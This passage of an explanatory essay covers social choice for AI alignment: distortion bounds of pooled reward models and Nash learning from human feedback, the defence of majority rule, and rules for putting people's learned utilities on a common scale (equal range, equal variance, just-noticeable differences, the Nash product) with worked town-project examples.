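| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

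The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about the strength of preferences. The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With $\beta=5$, this happens when 2.5% of people value one option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value that option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. That option has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with 0.010 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

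These bounds assume a free choice among the options. Developers usually also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behavior, and the pooled fit can then do far worse. In one construction, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer $c$, and fitting them puts two rarer answers in the wrong order. If the limit prevents the chatbot from giving answer $c$, the chatbot has to choose between those two answers. Distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no bound if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. In this analysis, direct preference optimization has the same distortion as training on a pooled reward model.

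Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It drops the scores and treats alignment as a game between two chatbots, where each wins when people prefer its answer to the other's. Without a limit on training, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a random mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average. If majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, the mixture includes all three. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is exactly $D(\beta)$, with or without the limit. That is a strong reason to prefer it for choosing answers, but it produces a mixture of options, not welfare scores that can be added across people.

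Distortion is a ratio of total utilities, so it also depends on where zero is set. In the example with $\beta=5$, adding 1 to everyone's utilities leaves every choice unchanged but shrinks the ratio from 2.53 to about 1.01. The bounds can be read as bounds on welfare ratios only if zero utility is the right point from which to measure benefits and a given amount of choice noise represents the same amount of welfare for everyone.

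### Majority rule as an aim in itself

These criticisms all judge pooled scores by total utility, a standard that a defender can reject. People vote on many things without measuring how much each voter cares, and few would call an election a failure for that reason. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that maximum likelihood makes sense when annotators are making noisy estimates of a common truth, but that when people disagree because their values differ, it may be better to ask which conditions a fair rule should meet.

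Counting preferences without weighing them avoids having to compare Ana's gains with Ben's, and it removes the incentive to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that nobody gains by lying if each person's report on each decision is reduced to a vote for one side and the votes are combined by a rule that never penalizes support. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda counts are more vulnerable to lying, since a voter can sometimes gain by ranking a rival option last. Their attraction is that, as Halpern and colleagues describe them, they favor broadly acceptable options over options that a narrow majority loves, though critics regard this as a bias toward blandness.

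This defense works for deciding what a shared chatbot should say, or which of two parks a town should build, but it doesn't justify treating the winning scores as amounts of welfare. Someone who thinks A should win because 60% prefer it has no reason to multiply 0.41 by the number of people affected and weigh the result against the cost of a hospital.

Majority rule also has a problem that does not depend on comparing people. Suppose ten people face ten decisions like the one between A and B, and each person is in the majority on six and in the minority on four. If gains add up within a life, following the majority every time gives each person $6\times1-4\times10=-34$ units compared with doing the opposite. All ten would vote against the package their separate votes produced. Anyone who defends majority rule and also accepts unanimity therefore has to say which decisions people should vote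 on together, and answering that well requires some idea of how much each decision matters to each person.

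## Putting separate estimators on a common scale

Giving each person a separate estimator keeps a record of how much each outcome matters to that person, which a pooled fit loses. The difficulty comes when someone adds the scores. Suppose Ana and Ben have each trained a personal estimator on choices between gambles, so that the gaps within each set of scores mean something. Their town can fund one of four projects:

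| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and only the units affect the choice here. If one of Ana's units is worth $w$ of Ben's, the totals are $w$ for A and $1+0.05w$ for B. So A wins if $w$ is above 1.053, and B wins if it is below. (C never beats B, and D comes last.)

The theorem deriving the sum from unit comparability takes $w$ as given. A normalization rescales each person's scores before adding them, so it is in effect a rule for choosing $w$.

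### Equal range and equal variance

The best-known rule rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting their lowest score from all their scores and dividing by the difference between their highest and lowest. This "zero-one rule" goes back at least to John Isbell in 1959. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for adding utilities scaled this way, which they called relative utilitarianism. (The classic distortion bounds also assume normalized utilities.) Ana's and Ben's scores already run from 0 to 1, so $w$ is 1 and B wins by 1.05 to 1.

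Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for giving everyone's scores the same variance, the average squared distance from that person's mean score. This means dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Ana's standard deviation is 0.43 and Ben's is 0.50, so $w$ is 1.17 and A wins by 2.35 to 2.12.

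They also consider four other measures of spread, two of which come from earlier remarks by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. Here is what each measure implies for the town:

| Quantity made equal | Ana | Ben | $w$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score minus mean (Sepielli) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 | B |
| Highest score minus lowest (range) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.17 | A |
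| Average gap between two options | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.31 | A |
| Mean minus lowest score (Sen) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1.90 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1.90 | A |

Sen and Sepielli offered their measures to show that equal range was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some measures are better than others at giving everyone an equal say in decisions. One person might score four options 0, 1, 1 and 1, while another scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1. These patterns are mirror images, so neither person should count for more, but equalizing the distance from the mean to the highest score gives the first person three times the weight of the second. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the lowest score does the reverse.

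Correlations show how equal variance gives Ana and Ben an equal say. With equal range, the correlation between the totals and the individual scores is 0.34 for Ana and 0.60 for Ben. With equal variance it is 0.47 for both, and the two correlations will match for any pair of people whose scores vary. (In larger groups they can differ, because people whose tastes are common pull the totals toward one another's favorites.)

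The main objection to equal range is that it depends only on each person's highest and lowest scores. Suppose Ben scores half of 100 situations 0 and the other half 1, while Ana scores one situation 0, one 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. Under equal range, an everyday drop from 1 to 0 for Ben counts as much as the whole distance between Ana's best and worst situations. Equal variance would give a difference in Ana's scores about seven times the weight of the same difference in Ben's.

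Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make this objection using moral theories instead of people, since someone unsure which theory is true faces the same problem of units. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal range makes one lie under the second theory as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and this would hold even if her confidence in the absolute ban were 0.000001%.

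They also derive several of the rules from two formal versions of equal say. Equal variance is the only rule they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both, and they recommend it tentatively.

### Stakes, option sets and lying

Equal say is a strange aim for someone who wants to maximize welfare. If every one of Ana's pleasures and pains were ten times as strong as Ben's, $w$ would be 10, and in Ben's units A would be worth 10 and B would be worth 1.5. Equal range would still choose B, because rescaling cancels the factor of ten in Ana's scores.

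Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes for a normalization. It might represent how people's utilities really compare. It might be a fair way to combine utilities even though the true comparison is different, for instance by stopping one person with extremely strong preferences from dominating every decision. Or it might provide a common scale where there is no fact about how utilities compare. The sum would be a total of welfare only if the normalization served the first purpose, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to that purpose.

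The problem of stakes is worst when the rule rescales scores separately for each decision. With only two options, every rule in the table makes the gap between Ana's scores equal to the gap between Ben's, even if she is choosing a sandwich filling and he is choosing whether to keep his leg. Adding the rescaled scores is then the same as taking a majority vote, which can produce cycles. If three people rank three options from best to worst as $x,y,z$; $y,z,x$; and $z,x,y$, and the rule chooses between each pair separately, it will choose $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$.

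Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to fix each person's scale once, across all the decisions that might arise. Ben's leg can then count for more than Ana's sandwich. But everybody still gets the same overall spread, so someone who feels everything faintly counts as much as someone who feels everything intensely.

Setting the scale once requires a list of possible situations and a weight for each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use as weights the probabilities a decision-maker would assign before having any evidence. An estimator's designers would more likely use a reference set of descriptions, and their choice of descriptions can determine the outcome.

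Suppose the town's list includes A twice, under two names. Ana's standard deviation rises to 0.482 and Ben's falls to 0.490, so $w$ falls to 1.02 and equal variance switches from A, Ana's favorite, to B. Duplicates don't affect equal range, but new extremes do. If the list gains a project that Ana scores 0 and Ben scores −1, his range doubles, $w$ becomes 2, and equal range switches from B to A, although the new project is the worst of the five.

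People can also gain by answering dishonestly. Under equal variance, Ben can get B instead of A by pretending that C is worthless to him. This concentrates his scores on B and raises B's total to 2.43, above A's 2.35. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same line of research, reports that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and is not a dictatorship can be manipulated by lying, and that options nobody chooses can affect its results.

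### Hausman's argument from the zero-one rule

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended equal range without appealing to fairness. He took literally the theory that a person's welfare is how closely the world matches their preferences, regardless of how they feel about it.

If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off in this sense. If both are at the top, both are completely satisfied. Suppose Jill's preferences then changed to match Ira's without affecting anything else about her welfare. She would be exactly as well off as Ira, so if she had been better or worse off than him before, her welfare would have both changed and stayed the same. Hausman concludes that everyone's top must count as equal, and so must everyone's bottom. If preferences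 have cardinal scales with upper and lower limits, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare positions in between.

The relevant range covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options in one decision. For rankings without a cardinal scale, only the top and the bottom are comparable. If a scale has no limits, every position is infinitely far from both ends, so no positions can be compared.

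Hausman doesn't recommend using the rule. Suppose Jill can imagine nothing better than a cottage, while Ira can imagine a palace. If they live in identical cottages, Jill scores 1 and Ira might score 0.3, so the rule counts Ira as much worse off merely because he can imagine something better. Hausman thinks results like this count against the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which made the rule unavoidable. He concludes that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because morality needs acceptable comparisons between people and preference satisfaction cannot provide them.

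Hausman argues that it makes no sense for two completely satisfied people to differ in how satisfied they are. Equal variance allows such a difference, because the distance from bottom to top is 2.35 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their alternatives show that the zero-one rule is clearly not the only way to compare, but this doesn't address Hausman's objection. A better reply is that "completely satisfied" describes a position in a ranking, and people in that position may still differ in how much they wanted what they got. Hausman would answer that this brings in a quantity beyond preference satisfaction.

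In a 1996 reply with the same title, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to support ethically acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people.

Hausman's argument implies that as personal estimators come closer to measuring only preference satisfaction, the case for giving everyone's estimator the same range gets stronger, but so does the reason to doubt that the result should be called welfare.

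### Counting just-noticeable differences

Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure, doesn't depend on anybody's best or worst option. In the modern version, a person has a utility function $u$ and a threshold $\delta$, and reliably prefers $x$ to $y$ only if $u(x)-u(y)$ exceeds $\delta$. Psychologists usually set the threshold at the difference people detect 75% of the time. Dividing a person's scores by $\delta$ converts them to just-noticeable differences.

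Argenziano and Gilboa argue in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016) that textbook economics discards information about the size of utility differences by assuming that indifference is transitive. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the standard counterexample in 1956. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so if indifference were transitive, people wouldn't care how sweet their coffee is. The number of noticeable steps between two options therefore indicates something about the size of the utility gap between them, but not the shape of the utility function within a single step.

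They prove that if individuals and society both have such thresholds, a weak condition on how society's preferences respond to individuals' preferences implies a weighted sum in which each person's weight is $1/\delta$. In 1975, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived equal weights for everyone's just-noticeable differences from the condition that an option is better if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. In a society of two people, Ana and Ben, a change is therefore an improvement if Ana just notices her gain and Ben's loss is slightly too small for him to notice. The same holds with their roles swapped, so a just-noticeable difference must count equally for both.

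Ng's condition assumes that losses don't matter if nobody notices them. This assumption is most plausible if welfare consists of feelings, and Ng (1997) holds that happiness is most people's ultimate objective.

Designers may already be using this rule by accident. Bradley-Terry scores are in units of choice noise, and a 75% choice rate corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. If designers train a separate estimator on each person's repeated noisy choices and add the raw scores, they are weighting people by their just-noticeable differences, each of which counts for 1.10 points.

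The trouble is that noticing a difference is a skill. If Ana's threshold is half of Ben's, the sum counts the same improvement twice as much for her. The same happens if Ben's choices are twice as noisy as hers. Argenziano and Gilboa remark that a kitchen scale would help someone distinguish nearly equal amounts of sugar. Under their rule, the scale would also shrink that person's threshold and so give their preferences more weight, unless the experimenter requires unaided perception.

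Their opening example is a single reserved parking space wanted by two professors, one of whom uses a wheelchair. For decisions like this, they suggest using age and health alone as a proxy to set utilities and weights, rather than measuring everyone's thresholds. That would probably give the right answer, but most of the support for it comes from ordinary judgments about who needs the space rather than from evidence about perception.

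In the town, either option could win under the rule. If the smallest gap Ana notices is 0.05 on her scale and the smallest Ben notices is 0.1 on his, A wins by 20 steps to 11. If their thresholds are swapped, B wins by 20.5 to 10.

### The Nash product

Another rule does without a common unit. It is named after John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining, and it multiplies people's gains over a baseline:

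$$N(x)=\big[u_1(x)-d_1\big]\times\big[u_2(x)-d_2\big]\times\dots\times\big[u_n(x)-d_n\big],$$

where $d_i$ is person $i$'s score at the baseline. Doubling Ana's scores doubles the product for every option, and adding a constant to them changes nothing, because it cancels. The ranking is therefore the same whatever zero and unit each person has. (The rule escapes the theorem about dictators because it compares every pair of options with a third point, the baseline.)

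With project D as the baseline, B has a product of 0.05 and all the other projects have 0, so B wins. But suppose that without any project Ben would lose something he now has, which puts his baseline at −1. The products are then 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so A wins. The result now depends on the choice of baseline, as it depended before on the choice of $w$. The baseline also limits where the rule applies, since an option that leaves someone below it makes their factor negative.

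The Nash product ranks options the same way as the sum of the logarithms of people's gains, so equal percentage increases in those gains count equally. With D as the baseline, A scores zero because Ben gains nothing from it, and A would still score zero if Ana gained a million times as much. The product does not measure total welfare, though it may be a reasonable way to share the proceeds of a bargain.

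### A common unit from changes to the world

All of these rules start from some feature of each person's utilities. Caradonna and Raines instead take their unit from the world, in the form of the common good described earlier. They represent it by transformations $\varphi_t$ that turn any social state $x$ into the same state with $t$ more units of the good. Adding 0 units must change nothing, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same result as adding 5. People's utilities have a common unit if, for every person, every state and every feasible amount,

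$$u_i(\varphi_t(x))=u_i(x)+t.$$

Apart from a technical condition, a given set of utilities has a common unit exactly when, at every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If people's interests conflict so much that no change benefits everybody, no rescaling can create a common unit. A common unit can also be missing when people agree about everything. If Ana and Ben have the same preferences but her utilities are twice his, any good that adds 1 to his utility adds 2 to hers.

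People with identical preferences must therefore have identical utilities, apart from an added constant. This excludes Jevons's case, in which one person has the same preferences as another but feels everything more strongly. Caradonna and Raines accept this limit because they aim to establish when a planner can consistently treat utilities as having the same unit, not to measure what people feel.

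Several units are often possible. Suppose the town can also choose among its projects by lottery. Let one unit of the common good be moving 1 percentage point of probability from D to A and another from D to C. This raises Ana's and Ben's expected scores by the same amount, so $w$ is 1 and B wins. Now let one unit be moving 1 point from D to A and 1.2 points from D to C. Ben's expected score rises 1.2 times as much as Ana's, so we divide his scores by 1.2 to express both in this unit. That makes $w$ equal to 1.2, and A wins. Changing the size of the second transfer can produce any positive $w$.

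Caradonna and Raines show that three familiar rules correspond to different units, for people who choose between lotteries over sums of money and all prefer more to less:

| One unit of the common good | Utilities in that unit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed transfer of probability between prizes that everyone welcomes | Expected utility, divided by what the person gains from the transfer | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
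| A fixed transfer from the lowest prize to the highest | Expected utility with the same range for everyone | Relative utilitarianism |
| Multiplying the chance of every prize except the lowest by a fixed factor | Logarithm of expected utility above the lowest prize | Nash product |

If people's preferences are diverse enough, transfers and multiplications of these kinds, and mixtures of the two, are the only common units. Caradonna and Raines take this as a reply to Sen and Weymark's objection that Harsanyi's use of expected utilities is arbitrary. The reply is partial. It gives a reason to add expected utilities or their logarithms rather than, say, their squares, but it leaves the weights open, as Harsanyi's theorem did, because each possible transfer gives its own weights.

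Caradonna and Raines also apply their method to taxes. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. Economists often measure each household's utility by the income it would need, at some reference prices, to be as well off as it is. Adding these amounts favors taxing the second good. Caradonna and Raines show that the amounts have no common unit, but that their logarithms can all be measured in units of proportional growth in consumption. Adding the logarithms favors taxing the first good.

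The reversal depends heavily on how much weight each household's losses get. Summing money amounts gives a proportional loss to the richest household three times the weight of the same proportional loss to one of the poorer households, while summing logarithms weights all three households equally. Caradonna and Raines have a good argument that the money amounts don't share a unit, but the case for proportional growth as the right unit has to be ethical.

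### How existing systems scale learned utilities

Some researchers already learn one utility function per person and combine the results. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that score an option by a weighted sum of its features. It treats each person's learned weights as a vector whose direction shows how that person trades features off against one another, and it sets every vector's length to 1.

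Changing the length of the final, collective arrow doesn't affect how it ranks options. Changing the length of an individual arrow can affect the collective ranking, because doubling the length of Ana's, for example, would pull the average toward her. Setting all the individual lengths to 1 is a normalization. It gives everyone's scores the same variance if options vary equally in every direction around their average, which Baharav and colleagues assume for their main theorem.

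Averaging the arrows then amounts to adding normalized utilities, and Baharav and colleagues object that this can ignore minorities. If 60% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 40% want, the average points in the majority's direction and the minority loses every comparison. They propose the angular mean, which minimizes the average squared angle to everyone's arrow. In this example, it lies 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's, and it agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on 40%. They prove that, under the same assumption, every group gets at least its proportional share.

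This guarantee is attractive for a shared decision rule, but a utilitarian has no reason to want it. A rule at 72° from the majority's arrow puts most of its weight on features that neither group cares about. The minority wins some comparisons largely because those features happen to favor it, whether or not it has much at stake in those comparisons.

In practice the choice of average may not matter much. Baharav and colleagues used arrows learned from the judgments of 137 people on dilemmas for self-driving cars, 404 on kidney allocation and 19 on food donations. The ordinary average and the angular mean differed by at most 1.2° in all three datasets. The ordinary average left someone with less than a proportional share only when they kept just the two features that divided people most, and in the kidney data that person got as little as 0.3 of a proportional share. Lengths also matter less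 when people agree, because the average of arrows that point in nearly the same direction points that way too, whatever their lengths.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, work in the other direction. They take people's utilities as known and try to infer from a policymaker's decisions how the policymaker combines them. They assume a power mean,

$$M=\big(w_1u_1^p+w_2u_2^p+\dots+w_nu_n^p\big)^{1/p},$$

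where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Setting $p=1$ gives a weighted sum, the limit as $p$ approaches 0 is a weighted Nash product, and as $p$ falls toward minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. Their test uses the utilities of 18 people involved in a food charity, which earlier researchers had learned from pairwise comparisons. Pardeshi and colleagues use the learned values directly and assume that all of them lie in one positive range.

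With this method, a difference in scale can therefore look like a moral view. Suppose a policymaker maximizes the plain sum of welfare, but Ana's estimator outputs all her utilities at half their true size. The best fit will give Ana twice the weight of anyone else, and the policymaker will seem to favor her.

The zero point of the scale also matters. A policymaker who maximizes the Nash product prefers utilities of (4, 4) to (1, 9), because 16 is greater than 9. If every score were 10 higher, the products would be 196 and 209, and the same choice would no longer maximize the Nash product. Explaining the choice would then require a $p$ below zero, so the policymaker would appear more averse to inequality.

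Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that learned utilities are not completely accurate. Their experiments show that the method can recover the weights and $p$ from enough noisy decisions. But they simulated those decisions from the same 18 sets of utilities that they gave the method, so any error in scale was the same in the decisions and the method's input, and could not affect the result.
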